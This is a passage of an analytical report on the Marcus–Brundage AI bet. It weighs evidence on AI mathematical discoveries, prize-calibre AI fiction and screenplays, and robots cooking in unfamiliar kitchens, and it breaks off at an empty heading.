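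Mathematicians at first learned little from the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, even though it was correct. The conjecture concerns functions that move points in space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two points can end up in the same place. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude found a function whose determinant is −2 everywhere but that sends three different points to the same place. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem, could check that the answer was right, but he couldn't see from it why such a function exists.

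In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) takes up the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", and that theorems are only a part of that. On this view, a proof that nobody understands is unfinished. Avigad and colleagues call the written version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof mostly incomprehensible, although the Lean version leaves little doubt that it is correct.

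The objection can't apply to every AI result, because Avigad and colleagues also praise two of them for adding to understanding: the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's work on how densely the zeros of the zeta function are spaced. Mathematicians have since built on both.

Thurston's standard may also be too strict for the bet, since Nobel committees have rewarded discoveries that nobody could explain. The 1987 physics prize went to two researchers who found ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, though they had no accepted theory of why this happens. But their discovery gave other physicists a great deal of new work, and it isn't clear that the Jacobian counterexample will do the same for mathematicians.

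### How much people guided the work

Alpöge, a specialist in the field, guided the approach to the Riemann proof until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Choosing the approach is often the hardest part of solving a famous problem, so his help is hard to describe as "little or no human involvement". In the work on Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, Peng mostly told the agents which known results to deal with first.

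Alpöge's account also shows that Claude did a large part of the work that he could not have done. If two people had worked this way, both would have deserved credit for the proof. But the bet doesn't depend on whether AI deserves credit. To show that Brundage has already won this task, someone would need a result in which people did little more than choose the problem.

Such results exist, but most are much less important. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes an agent that worked autonomously on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. In August, OpenAI solved ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. That matters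 little for this task, which doesn't require AI to make discoveries reliably.

It is often hard to find out what people contributed. In an experiment called First Proof, mathematicians posted ten research problems and gave AI companies and the public a week to solve them. The AI systems solved at least six, but the organisers couldn't always tell how much the mathematicians using them had helped, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. The organisers planned a second round with more controls. Some developers are open about human help, such as Axiom Math, which describes one of its results as the product of weeks of collaboration between people and AI.

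The Navier–Stokes result also raised the question of where an AI system gets its ideas. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on a related problem, partly with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. After he learned of OpenAI's approach, he suspected that the company had used their logs. OpenAI told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation it was impossible for his prompts of the previous two months to have influenced the system. Earlier that week, it had told reporters it couldn't rule out that the pair's use of Codex had helped improve its models, according to Wright (2026), in *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*. If the central idea had come from the pair's work with Codex, people would have contributed heavily to the proof even if nobody at OpenAI guided the model, but there is no public evidence that the idea came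 from that work.

Researchers have raised a similar doubt about the CRISPR-like system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on transcripts of users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. Even if Anthropic is right, the discovery is less original than it first appeared, because another group had already made nearly the same one.

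### Whether the discovery task is done

The best case that AI has met the condition rests on the local smoothing proof rather than the Riemann hypothesis. The result implies two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn, which people did not settle in three dimensions until 2025. If OpenAI's researchers did little more than pose the problem, the proof is important enough and independent enough. Someone arguing for Brundage could add that people win the highest honours for less, and that counting a discovery only after others have absorbed it would exclude anything from late 2027.

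Buckmaster called AI's new ability in mathematics "a Deep Blue-Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. His comparison doesn't show that AI has met the bet's condition, which requires AI to make a discovery that shifts a paradigm. AI may well have caused a paradigm shift in how people do mathematics, but it would have done so as a powerful new tool, not by making a discovery.

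The case against is that no single result clearly meets all three conditions. The Riemann proof is important enough, but a specialist guided it. The Erdős problems needed little guidance, but nobody would compare them with Nobel-winning work. The local smoothing proof comes closest, and the remaining doubt is whether it has changed how mathematicians think. A sceptical judge could also insist on a discovery about the natural world, where an AI system can't confirm its ideas by running Lean and often needs people to do experiments.

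The case against Brundage is stronger in December 2026 if the judges read "paradigm-shifting" strictly. If they take it to mean no more than a discovery of the first rank, he already has a good claim, and the remaining dispute is about human help. They could settle that by giving a system a list of major open problems with no hints and logging everything people did. At the $2,000 per problem that OpenAI reported in August, the bet's suggested $1 million would pay for 500 attempts.

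## Writing prize-calibre books and screenplays

The tasks in the 2024 bet also include writing Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, and Oscar-calibre screenplays, in each case with little or no human involvement. Brundage can win only if AI completes at least one of the tasks involving books, screenplays and discoveries. In September 2026, Marcus listed writing Pulitzer-worthy novels and articles among the things the smartest people can do and machines still struggle with.

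The book task seems to require AI to write both fiction and non-fiction, so a system that wrote a superb novel but couldn't write serious history would fail. But neither the book task nor the screenplay task contains the word "reliably", so a handful of successes might be enough.

### What "calibre" could mean

On the strictest reading, an AI-written book would have to win a Pulitzer, which depends on more than the book's quality. Under The Pulitzer Prizes' *2026 Plan of Award* (2026), a jury in each category nominates three books, and the Pulitzer Board can pick one, replace them all, or withhold the prize if no book gets a majority of its votes. The Board gave no prize for fiction in 2012, but people didn't take that to mean Americans had written no good novels that year.

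Reaching a shortlist is a more sensible standard. *Book Prizes Don't Work How You Think* (Makkai, 2026) describes panels that read a great many books, usually draw up a shortlist and almost always choose a winner. Makkai is a novelist who chaired the 2026 Pulitzer fiction jury and has judged six book prizes in eight years. If prizes work this way, a book has prize calibre when a well-read panel would keep it among the best few of its year.

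The judges could also ask whether qualified readers rate an AI's work as highly as shortlisted books when they don't know who wrote each one. This test fits the bet best because it depends only on the writing.

### Why the awards can't settle it

The Pulitzer rules for books don't mention AI. Editor & Publisher (2024) reported that when the Board began asking entrants about AI, it asked only journalists. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Marjorie Miller, who administers the prizes, has said that entries should not rely on AI for writing or editing, but she was discussing journalism.

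The Pulitzer Prizes' *Books Submission FAQ, Guidelines and Requirements* restricts the book prizes to authors who are US citizens, permanent residents or long-time residents, so a machine still can't enter. Someone who entered a machine-written book would have to claim to be its author, and that claim would be false unless the person had been more than a little involved in writing it.

The Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) requires screenplays to be "human-authored" and lets the Academy ask for details of how people used AI. A screenplay that met the bet's condition on human involvement would therefore be ineligible for an Oscar. The rule could change, since the Academy plans to review its approach every year, but its president told Euronews (2026) that it would always put human authorship at the centre of eligibility. The Writers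 Guild of America's 2023 contract also denies screenwriting credit to AI-generated text, according to The Next Web.

Timing is a further obstacle. Entries for the 2027 Pulitzers closed in October 2026, and books published in 2027 compete for prizes that the Board will announce in spring 2028. The bet's judges may take months over their decision, so they could wait for that announcement, but they would probably learn nothing about AI from it. A screenplay must also be made into a film before it can win an Oscar. Making the film usually costs far more than the $1 million suggested in the bet, and voters will have seen the work of a director and actors as well as a writer.

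An AI-written book could win a prize without anyone noticing. Thompson (2026) reports in *Canada's literary awards say publishers are in best position* that Canada's Giller Prize and Writers' Trust both bar AI-written works but largely rely on publishers to find them. An undetected win would help Brundage only if someone revealed that AI had written the book.

### Blind comparisons of short passages

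The best evidence on literary quality comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate creative writing (MFA) programmes. The writers and three language models had to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Nobel and Pulitzer winners. Each received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the new passage.

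In a second experiment, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages and had a model describe what happens in each. Each copy then learned to turn the descriptions back into its author's prose.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged a pair that included their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios in the paper.

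| Readers and question | Prompted models | GPT-4o trained on the author |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| MFA writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The writers strongly preferred human passages to those from prompted models, but modestly preferred the AI passages once the models were trained on a single author. The training also removed many of the clichés that had made AI passages recognizable. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from the trained ones. Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author.

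These results are impressive, but they fall well short of Pulitzer calibre. The human passages were imitations by writers near the start of their careers, and nobody asked readers whether AI's passages were as well written as the originals. The description of what should happen in each passage also came from the acclaimed author's own text, so AI didn't have to come up with anything worth writing about. The trained models wrote only 30 passages, totalling at most 13,500 words.

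General readers barely agreed about quality. Their agreement on the trained models' pairs was 0.12, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.67 among the MFA writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI's. Judged by general readers' preferences, then, AI already matches people over a few hundred words. Expert panels decide literary prizes, so the MFA writers' choices are more relevant to the bet.

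*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used a similar design, with 28 expert and 131 lay judges, and also concluded that models reach expert level after training on high-quality books. Its experts again came from MFA programmes and both wrote and judged, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

Hiding the author's identity may matter less than expected. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers gave short stories an average of 4.72 when told a person had written them, 4.52 when told AI had, and 4.37 when told nothing. The differences were not statistically significant, but with only about 250 readers across three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a penalty of a third of a point.

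Blinding may also fail with some readers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which 4,600 participants told AI text from human text with 50% to 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. People who used language models every day for writing did much better, at least with non-fiction. A panel of AI experts might therefore spot the machine's book within a few pages.

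### From a passage to a book

A 100,000-word novel contains about 220 passages of 450 words, and they have to work together. If each passage had a 1% chance of contradicting something earlier, the novel would have only an 11% chance of containing no contradictions. Contradictions are probably the easiest faults to repair, since another model can read the draft and list them. A slow middle or a character's too-sudden change of heart is harder to notice, because every passage may be fine by itself.

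Length alone no longer prevents AI from writing a book. A million-token context window can hold several novels, and Claude's agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler. But the agents could test the compiler after every change, and there is no equivalent test for a novel.

In 2025 Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that models couldn't yet balance coherence, quality, theme and plot over thousands of words, but that doing so was "merely a matter of time". Nobody seems to have published a blind comparison of whole books by AI and by people since then.

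The closest evidence comes from *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), in which avid readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts, about 25 to 30 pages. They found it hard to tell which translation was AI's, but they still preferred the human versions, praising them for immersion and naturalness. The quality of the AI translations also varied more within a book. A translator gets the plot, characters and structure from the original, so most of this unevenness must have been in the prose. An AI novelist would have to keep its prose even over a book twelve times as long as these excerpts, and also invent the plot, characters and structure.

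For non-fiction, the Pulitzers for history and biography require books to be "appropriately documented", and winning books often draw on years of interviews and on undigitised papers. If people did that research for the AI, their involvement would be more than a little. An AI system could search digital archives and email questions to witnesses, but it would have to choose a subject that needed no other research.

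A feature screenplay is much shorter than a book, perhaps 25,000 words. It is mostly dialogue and brief description, so there is less prose to keep consistent. Imitating an author's style, the skill that training improved most in AI, is also less useful for a screenplay.

### Prizes that AI-assisted writing has won

AI has already helped to win literary prizes, usually with a person doing much of the work. The table shows six of the most relevant cases from the list Yu keeps in *Award-Winning AI Literature*.

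| Work | Prize | AI's share | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sympathy Tower Tokyo", a novel by Rie Kudan | Akutagawa Prize, 2024 | About one page of 143 | The prize stood |
| "Výsledky vzniku", a poetry collection | Slovakia's annual prize for an original poetry book, 2021 | Two people chose and lightly edited a model's poems | – |
| "The Land of Machine Memories", a short story | Second prize in a Chinese science fiction competition, 2023 | All the prose, after 66 rounds of prompting | – |
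| "Modest Skill 'Tidying Up' Is the Strongest!", a web novel | Grand prize, AlphaPolis Fantasy Novel Awards, 2025 | A large majority, according to its author | AlphaPolis cancelled the print edition |
| "C'était ça ou mourir", a novel by Thélyson Orélien | Prix du Roman Fnac, 2026 | Unknown; the author denies using AI | The publisher dropped the author |
| "The Blue Fighter", a short story by Simbarashe Kundizeza | Caine Prize, 2026 | Disputed; the author denies using AI | The prize opened a review |

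The AlphaPolis novel comes closest to what the bet requires, since AI wrote most of a long story, which won both the grand prize and the readers' vote. But the contest was for popular web fantasy, and what its readers enjoyed may not be what a Pulitzer jury looks for. The Chinese competition was a fair blind test because its organiser hid AI's role from the judges, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, since 18 stories shared second prize and about 90 of some 200 entries won something.

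Another case on Yu's list suggests how much human writing used to matter. Kamome Ashizawa made 101 stories with AI in three weeks for a Japanese competition that allows its use. The one that won a prize in 2022 was mostly Ashizawa's own writing, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated. In 2026, three of the four winners in the competition's general division had used AI, though one seems to have used it only to name a fictional disease.

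The Orélien case shows how hard it can be to establish what AI contributed. On 25 September 2026, the Goncourt Academy removed his novel, a bestselling debut, from its longlist after online accusations of AI use. Orélien called the campaign racially motivated and promised a file proving his authorship (Hürriyet Daily News, *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*). In October his publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, said that metadata in some documents showed the use of AI, and that it would neither reprint the book nor publish him again (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026, *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after finding evidence of AI use*). Boréal still didn't know how much of the novel AI had written, and without that figure the book can't count for either side of the bet, however good it is.

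In Kundizeza's case, the main evidence was a score from Pangram, which flagged almost the whole story. By 21 October the Caine Prize had announced no finding. According to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), the prize's 2027 rules exclude AI-generated text even if a person has rewritten it, and require a writer's consent before anyone runs a detector. As more prizes adopt such rules, writers who have used AI heavily have more reason to hide it, which makes the public record less useful to the bet's judges. One new French prize instead welcomes machine-made novels, and Dancey-Downs expresses dismay at this in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*.

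Few people have filmed a screenplay written mainly by AI. The best-known feature is probably "The Last Screenwriter" (2024), whose director, Peter Luisi, gave ChatGPT a premise and credited it with the script. A London cinema cancelled the premiere after complaints. The film attracted more attention for its authorship than for the quality of its writing, and the model that wrote the script is now several generations old.

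### Whether AI could do it by the end of 2027

Someone backing Brundage could point out that a 2024 model beat MFA writers on short passages after $81 of training and generation. The bet allows more than 10,000 times as much. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the price of generating 100,000 words at $3, so a system could draft 1,000 novels of that length for $3,000, have other models compare them, and revise the best. Even at 100 times that price, the drafts would cost $300,000. No person would have to choose among the drafts, and the bet doesn't require the rejected ones to be good.

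This plan depends on the models having good enough taste to find the best draft. Taste is harder to teach them than mathematics, where Lean can check a proof at once. At 250 words per minute, a reader needs nearly seven hours for a 100,000-word novel and less than two minutes for a 450-word passage. At $15 an hour, the rate paid to general readers in the passage experiments, 10,000 comparisons between pairs of novels would cost about $2 million, while the same number between pairs of passages would cost about $9,000. A model can read a novel far more quickly, but a writing model trained on its preferences will learn to produce what that model prefers, which may not be what human readers prefer.

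Forecasters have been more hopeful about films than this might suggest. On Metaculus' *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023), the median forecast from 100 people was July 2030, with a 25% chance of it happening before mid-July 2027. Making a whole film is much harder than writing a script, though critical acclaim is a lower standard than Oscar calibre.

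By December 2026, AI could write excellent passages, but nobody had shown that it could write an excellent book. AI seems more likely to complete the screenplay task first, because a script is shorter and the task doesn't require non-fiction. It will probably still be unable to complete the book task at the end of 2027, mainly because that task requires both fiction and non-fiction and allows so little human research. Models have improved quickly enough in other areas that neither forecast deserves much confidence.

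### A test the judges could run

The judges could collect nine novels: three by the AI system, three past Pulitzer finalists that are not widely known, and three well-reviewed novels that were never finalists. Twelve experienced prize jurors from outside the United States would read all nine, in identical formatting and without the authors' names. Each would pick three for a shortlist. If they chose at random, each novel would get four votes on average. The AI system would pass if its novels got about as many votes as the finalists.

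The system would get one short instruction, the same for every novel. People could spend the bet's ten person-weeks training it on prize-winning books beforehand, but they couldn't supply a plot, edit a draft or choose which three novels to submit. Afterwards the jurors would say which books they recognised and which they suspected an AI had written, so that the judges could set aside compromised readings.

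Non-fiction would need the same arrangement plus fact-checkers. For screenplays, the judges could use unfilmed scripts, because jurors would recognise the scripts of nominated films. The Black List, an annual survey of film executives' favourite unproduced screenplays, would be a good source, since several scripts on it later won Oscars.

Twelve jurors would need about 720 hours to read nine novels, which would cost $72,000 at $100 an hour. Non-fiction would add about the same, and screenplays $18,000. The total of $162,000, before fact-checking, is well below the bet's suggested $1 million of computing for each task.

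The three novels that were never finalists test whether the jurors can recognise Pulitzer calibre. If the jurors can't tell them from the finalists, a good score for AI would show only that it can write a publishable novel, and the judges would need more readers to decide whether its work is of Pulitzer calibre.

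## Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen

The 2022 offer includes one physical task, to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. This requires more than Wozniak's coffee test, and the 2024 bet dropped it along with the other physical tasks. Forecasters thought it far less likely than the film and novel tasks, which they put at 99%. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* was a 26% chance before 2030, with the middle half of forecasts between 12% and 54%. The median was still 26% in September 2025, when Manifold traders put the chance at 24%. Most of the robot results below came after these forecasts.

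### What a robot has to do

Suppose someone asks a robot for a mushroom omelette in a house it has never entered. The eggs, the pan and the whisk could be behind any of a dozen doors, and the salt and sugar may be in unlabelled jars. The robot has to grip an egg without dropping or crushing it. Wet mushrooms slip, and thin slices stick to the knife. A gas flame and an electric ring heat a pan at different speeds, so the robot has to judge when the eggs are done by looking at them instead of relying on a fixed cooking time.

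The robot also has to notice its mistakes. If a piece of shell falls into the bowl, the robot must see it and take it out. Some mistakes aren't visible: a salad cut on the same board as raw chicken looks fine, so the robot has to remember what the board has touched. Hot oil and knives also make a clumsy movement much more dangerous than it would be with a basket of laundry.

Robots have become fairly agile, but *π0.5* (2025), an announcement from the robot AI company Physical Intelligence, says the biggest challenge is doing even simple tasks in new places with new objects. The company's robots use a vision-language-action model, a language model extended to take in camera images and output movements. Given the command "place the dishes in the sink", the model first writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the cup". Then, 50 times a second, it sets target positions for the arms and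 grippers and target speeds for the wheeled base. It learns mostly by imitating recorded examples, many of them from people steering a robot by remote control.

These robots have two-finger grippers and rely on cameras and the positions of their own joints. The 2025 version had no separate system for detecting collisions, a gap that matters more near a stove than near a sink. Other companies have focused more on hands. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips. 1X's home robot, NEO, has hands that can sense touch, control their force and get wet, but Vargas (2026) points out in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable software before it can do everyday chores.

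### The Metaculus criteria

Metaculus requires a public and credible demonstration before 2030. A robot must cook in at least three kitchens it did not see in training and prepare at least twenty non-trivial dishes. Each dish must come from an ordinary cookbook, combine at least three ingredients and involve more than plating and microwaving them. At most 1% of dishes may fail, and a dish fails if, for any reason, the robot doesn't produce the recognisable, edible food it set out to make.

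The kitchens must be ordinary ones. The robot may take up to a week to learn where things are and how to use them. After that, it must take no more than 30% longer to prepare meals than a professional cook does on average. If nobody has measured that average, forecasters can use the times in a cookbook or ask professional cooks.

Some of the criteria are generous. A person needs minutes, not a week, to find the pans, and a dull omelette is still edible. The criteria also don't mention safety, so a robot that made a good omelette but left the gas on would not fail.

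The limit on failures is strict, but twenty dishes can't show that a robot meets it. If a robot fails at each dish with probability p, independently, the chance that it cooks n dishes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1%, a judge needs enough dishes that a robot with p = 1% would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

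Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 dishes with no failures, or 473 with one. At the same confidence, a perfect record over twenty dishes rules out only failure rates above about 14%.

A test of 299 dishes would be feasible, taking about 200 hours at 40 minutes per dish. But good robots would often fail it. A robot that fails at one dish in 200, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of a perfect record over 299 dishes, and one that fails at one in 1,000 has a 74% chance.

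A judge wouldn't learn much about a fourth kitchen from seeing more dishes cooked in the same three. A robot that can't cook in one kitchen out of five still has a 51% chance of managing all three in the test. For a judge to be 95% confident that a robot can cope with at least nine kitchens in ten, it would have to succeed in 29 without a failure. For a claim about an "arbitrary" kitchen, I would rather see ten dishes in each of 30 kitchens than a hundred in each of three.

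### Tidying homes they had not seen

Robots have made clear progress at housework in unfamiliar homes, though mostly at tidying. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 400 hours of housework by wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes, plus a much larger amount of other data. They tested it in three homes it had never seen. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, usually in two to five minutes, with nobody steering them. They succeeded consistently, but the scoring gave partial credit, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%.

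In separate tests in mock homes, the model did about as well as one trained on data from those homes. This is evidence that a robot doesn't need to practise in every house it will work in, at least for simple chores.

Figure published a larger test in September 2026. Its founder, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its humanoid without new training. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) without remote control, according to the Chinese technology report *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026). The same robot succeeded only 9% of the time without pretraining on Figure's large collection of human behaviour.

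The homes and objects were new to the robot, but PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) explains that Figure had trained a version of the model for each of the three chores. A cook needs many more skills than that and has to choose among them.

A general-purpose language model may be able to choose which skills a robot should use. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's Astra to a humanoid with a small set of ready-made skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In a kitchen it had not seen before, the robot gathered up coffee bags and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and juice. Astra could presumably provide plenty of recipes, but the robot would need skills such as chopping and stirring to follow them.

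### Robots that have handled food

A later Physical Intelligence model, from April 2026, came closer to cooking. Ai, Amin and colleagues report in *π0.7* that it could slice a courgette, peel vegetables, and make espresso and a peanut butter sandwich, all tasks it had seen in training. It often succeeded more than 90% of the time at such tasks, but only 60% to 80% of the time at new ones.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot given the new task of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. Given only the command, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then trained the model on those spoken instructions, and the robot did about as well on its own as it had with coaching. The week of learning in the Metaculus criteria might well allow this kind of coaching, since people also learn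 to use an unfamiliar appliance by being shown.

Two other demonstrations in 2026 produced something closer to a meal. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a robot called SeeLight S1 that served breakfast. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) describes an uncut video of the robot making a burger.

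| Robot | Food | Time | Human help | Main problem under the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7, April | Sweet potato in an air fryer | Up to five minutes of handling | Spoken coaching at first, then none | Only one ingredient |
| SeeLight S1, June | Bread and microwaved chicken, in a model apartment | Under eight minutes | Not stated | Too little preparation |
| Tau humanoid, November | Burger with cheese and lettuce | Video runs at four times normal speed | A remote operator guides the AI | A person helped to control it |

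Of the three, only the burger would clearly count as a non-trivial dish. The robot unpacked the ingredients, cooked, assembled the burger and cleaned up. This shows that a robot's arms and hands are good enough to make a burger, but not how much of the work the AI could have done alone.

None of these demonstrations gives a failure rate for whole dishes. A rough calculation shows that a robot can usually succeed at short tasks and still rarely finish a dish. If a dish consists of ten short tasks and the robot succeeds at each 80% of the time, it will finish the dish about 11% of the time. If it notices every failure and can try each task up to five times, with independent attempts, it will finish 99.7% of the time. Recovering from mistakes is therefore at least as important as avoiding them. But each new attempt takes time, and some mistakes, such as burning an onion, can't be undone.

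### Who is controlling the robot

Remote control makes many videos of household robots hard to interpret. The Metaculus criteria don't mention it, but the question is about what an AI can do, so a remote-controlled robot shouldn't count. In October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six robot makers and found that only three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous. Five had no label, though that doesn't mean a person was controlling the robot.

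1X is more open about this. Its robot NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that operators would control it at first, which raises doubts about customers' privacy. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that in October NEO was on sale but still worked under an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. Operators' work can also become training data, so a robot may need them less later.

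### Machines that bring their own kitchen

Purpose-built cooking machines are much further along. One in Changsha, China, makes chilli fried pork in just over two minutes, using AI to control the heat, timing and seasoning, according to China Daily's *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes* (2026). Wilkins's *Chinese Companies Are Unleashing AI-Powered Robo-Chefs* (2026) reported that companies showed several advanced cooking robots at a conference in Beijing the same month.

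A machine like the one in Changsha can make excellent food, but this is weak evidence that AI can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The machine's designers choose the pan, the burner and where the ingredients go, so it never has to search a cupboard or work out how to use a strange stove. Its cooking does suggest that controlling heat and timing is not the main obstacle once the equipment is familiar.

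### How fast robots might improve

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, called a forecast of a billion humanoid robots a "hallucination" when Marcus asked him about it. He said that no deployed humanoid was "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human", and that the rate of improvement was "not even 0.1 per year". If he meant a tenth of a percentage point, ten years of progress would add at most one point.

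Brooks was talking about robots at work, whereas the 2022 offer is about what AI can do. A single robot that cooked well in a few test kitchens could satisfy the criteria even if no company found it worth selling. It also wouldn't have to be a humanoid. Physical Intelligence's robots, for example, move on wheels. But Brooks's doubts about productivity are relevant to the speed requirement, because a robot working at 1% of a person's pace would take two days to make a 30-minute meal.

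Developers expect faster progress because they think robots are starting to benefit from data as language models did. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says that once a model can recombine what it has learned, its abilities grow "more than linearly with the amount of data", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. His company's best example is the air fryer. A search of the training data found only two episodes of the company's own robots closing one, plus some from a public dataset. But Ai and colleagues admit they can't be sure which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data.

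Figure is relying on videos of people, which are much easier to collect than recordings of robots. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced a partnership with Brookfield, a property company with over 100,000 homes, to build a larger collection of these videos. Figure also reports that its robot's success rate rises predictably with the amount of pretraining data.

If that continues, robots could still be short of the Metaculus standard in 2029. Pretraining roughly halved Figure's failure rate, from 91% to 44%. Getting to 1% would take between five and six more halvings. If failures halved every year from September 2026, the robot would reach 1% in early 2032, and if they halved every six months, in mid-2029. Both dates are for towels, beds and living rooms, and cooking is harder. Robots could improve faster than either rate, as AI has in mathematics, but they can't practise on real food as quickly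 or cheaply as a model can check proofs in Lean.

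## Who counts which tasks as achieved, and why they differ

Marcus has commented on the ten tasks several times since making the 2024 bet, and his count of those achieved has stayed at or near zero. Brundage doesn't seem to have published a count. The few other people who have scored the list or traded on it disagree with Marcus more about what the tasks require than about what AI has done.

### The counts so far

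Soon after making the bet, Marcus (2025) predicted with "high confidence" in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were "reliably solved". In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he wrote that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)" by the end of 2025. By his count, sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for the year came true.

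Marcus's prediction about the tasks was fairly safe, since any number from zero to four would have made it correct. In his predictions for 2026, he gives no new number but says that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027.

On 2 September 2026 Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day, and Marcus (2026) called it impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He was especially pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar games, an approach he had argued for for nearly a decade. But he still knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and said it would be great to see whether Astra could make progress on them.

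Marcus described his comments on Astra as very tentative and pointed out that enthusiasts had been able to try it early, while sceptics had not. His count of zero therefore means he knew of no success, not that anyone had given AI the ten tasks and watched it fail. He also wrote before the mathematical results of October and November, so he may count differently now.

At least one independent scorer came close to Marcus's count for 2025. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, reviewed a large collection of forecasts and marked his prediction about the tasks as correct. She thought AI could "perhaps" pass the reading comprehension task, presumably the one about novels, but couldn't do as many as four of the ten.

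The same collection includes a 2025 forecast in which Brundage expected, "very roughly", something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. If that happens, he will probably win, though "most respects" could leave out writing a great novel. The forecast is about the end of the bet, so it doesn't show how many tasks he would count as achieved today.

Traders on Manifold were much more generous than Marcus. In September 2025 they gave a 28% chance that AI would solve more than four of the tasks before the end of that year.

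The most public disagreement came with Astra's release. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. It included the ten tasks after Marcus cited them in reply to Huang.

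That comparison shows how easily a count can combine results from different systems. For the Turing test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra, and Astra then formalised the proof. The discovery shouldn't count as something Astra can do, but it probably should count when scoring the 2024 bet, because Marcus and Brundage rule out only the use of ten completely separate systems.

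### How forecasters could expect Marcus both to win and to lose

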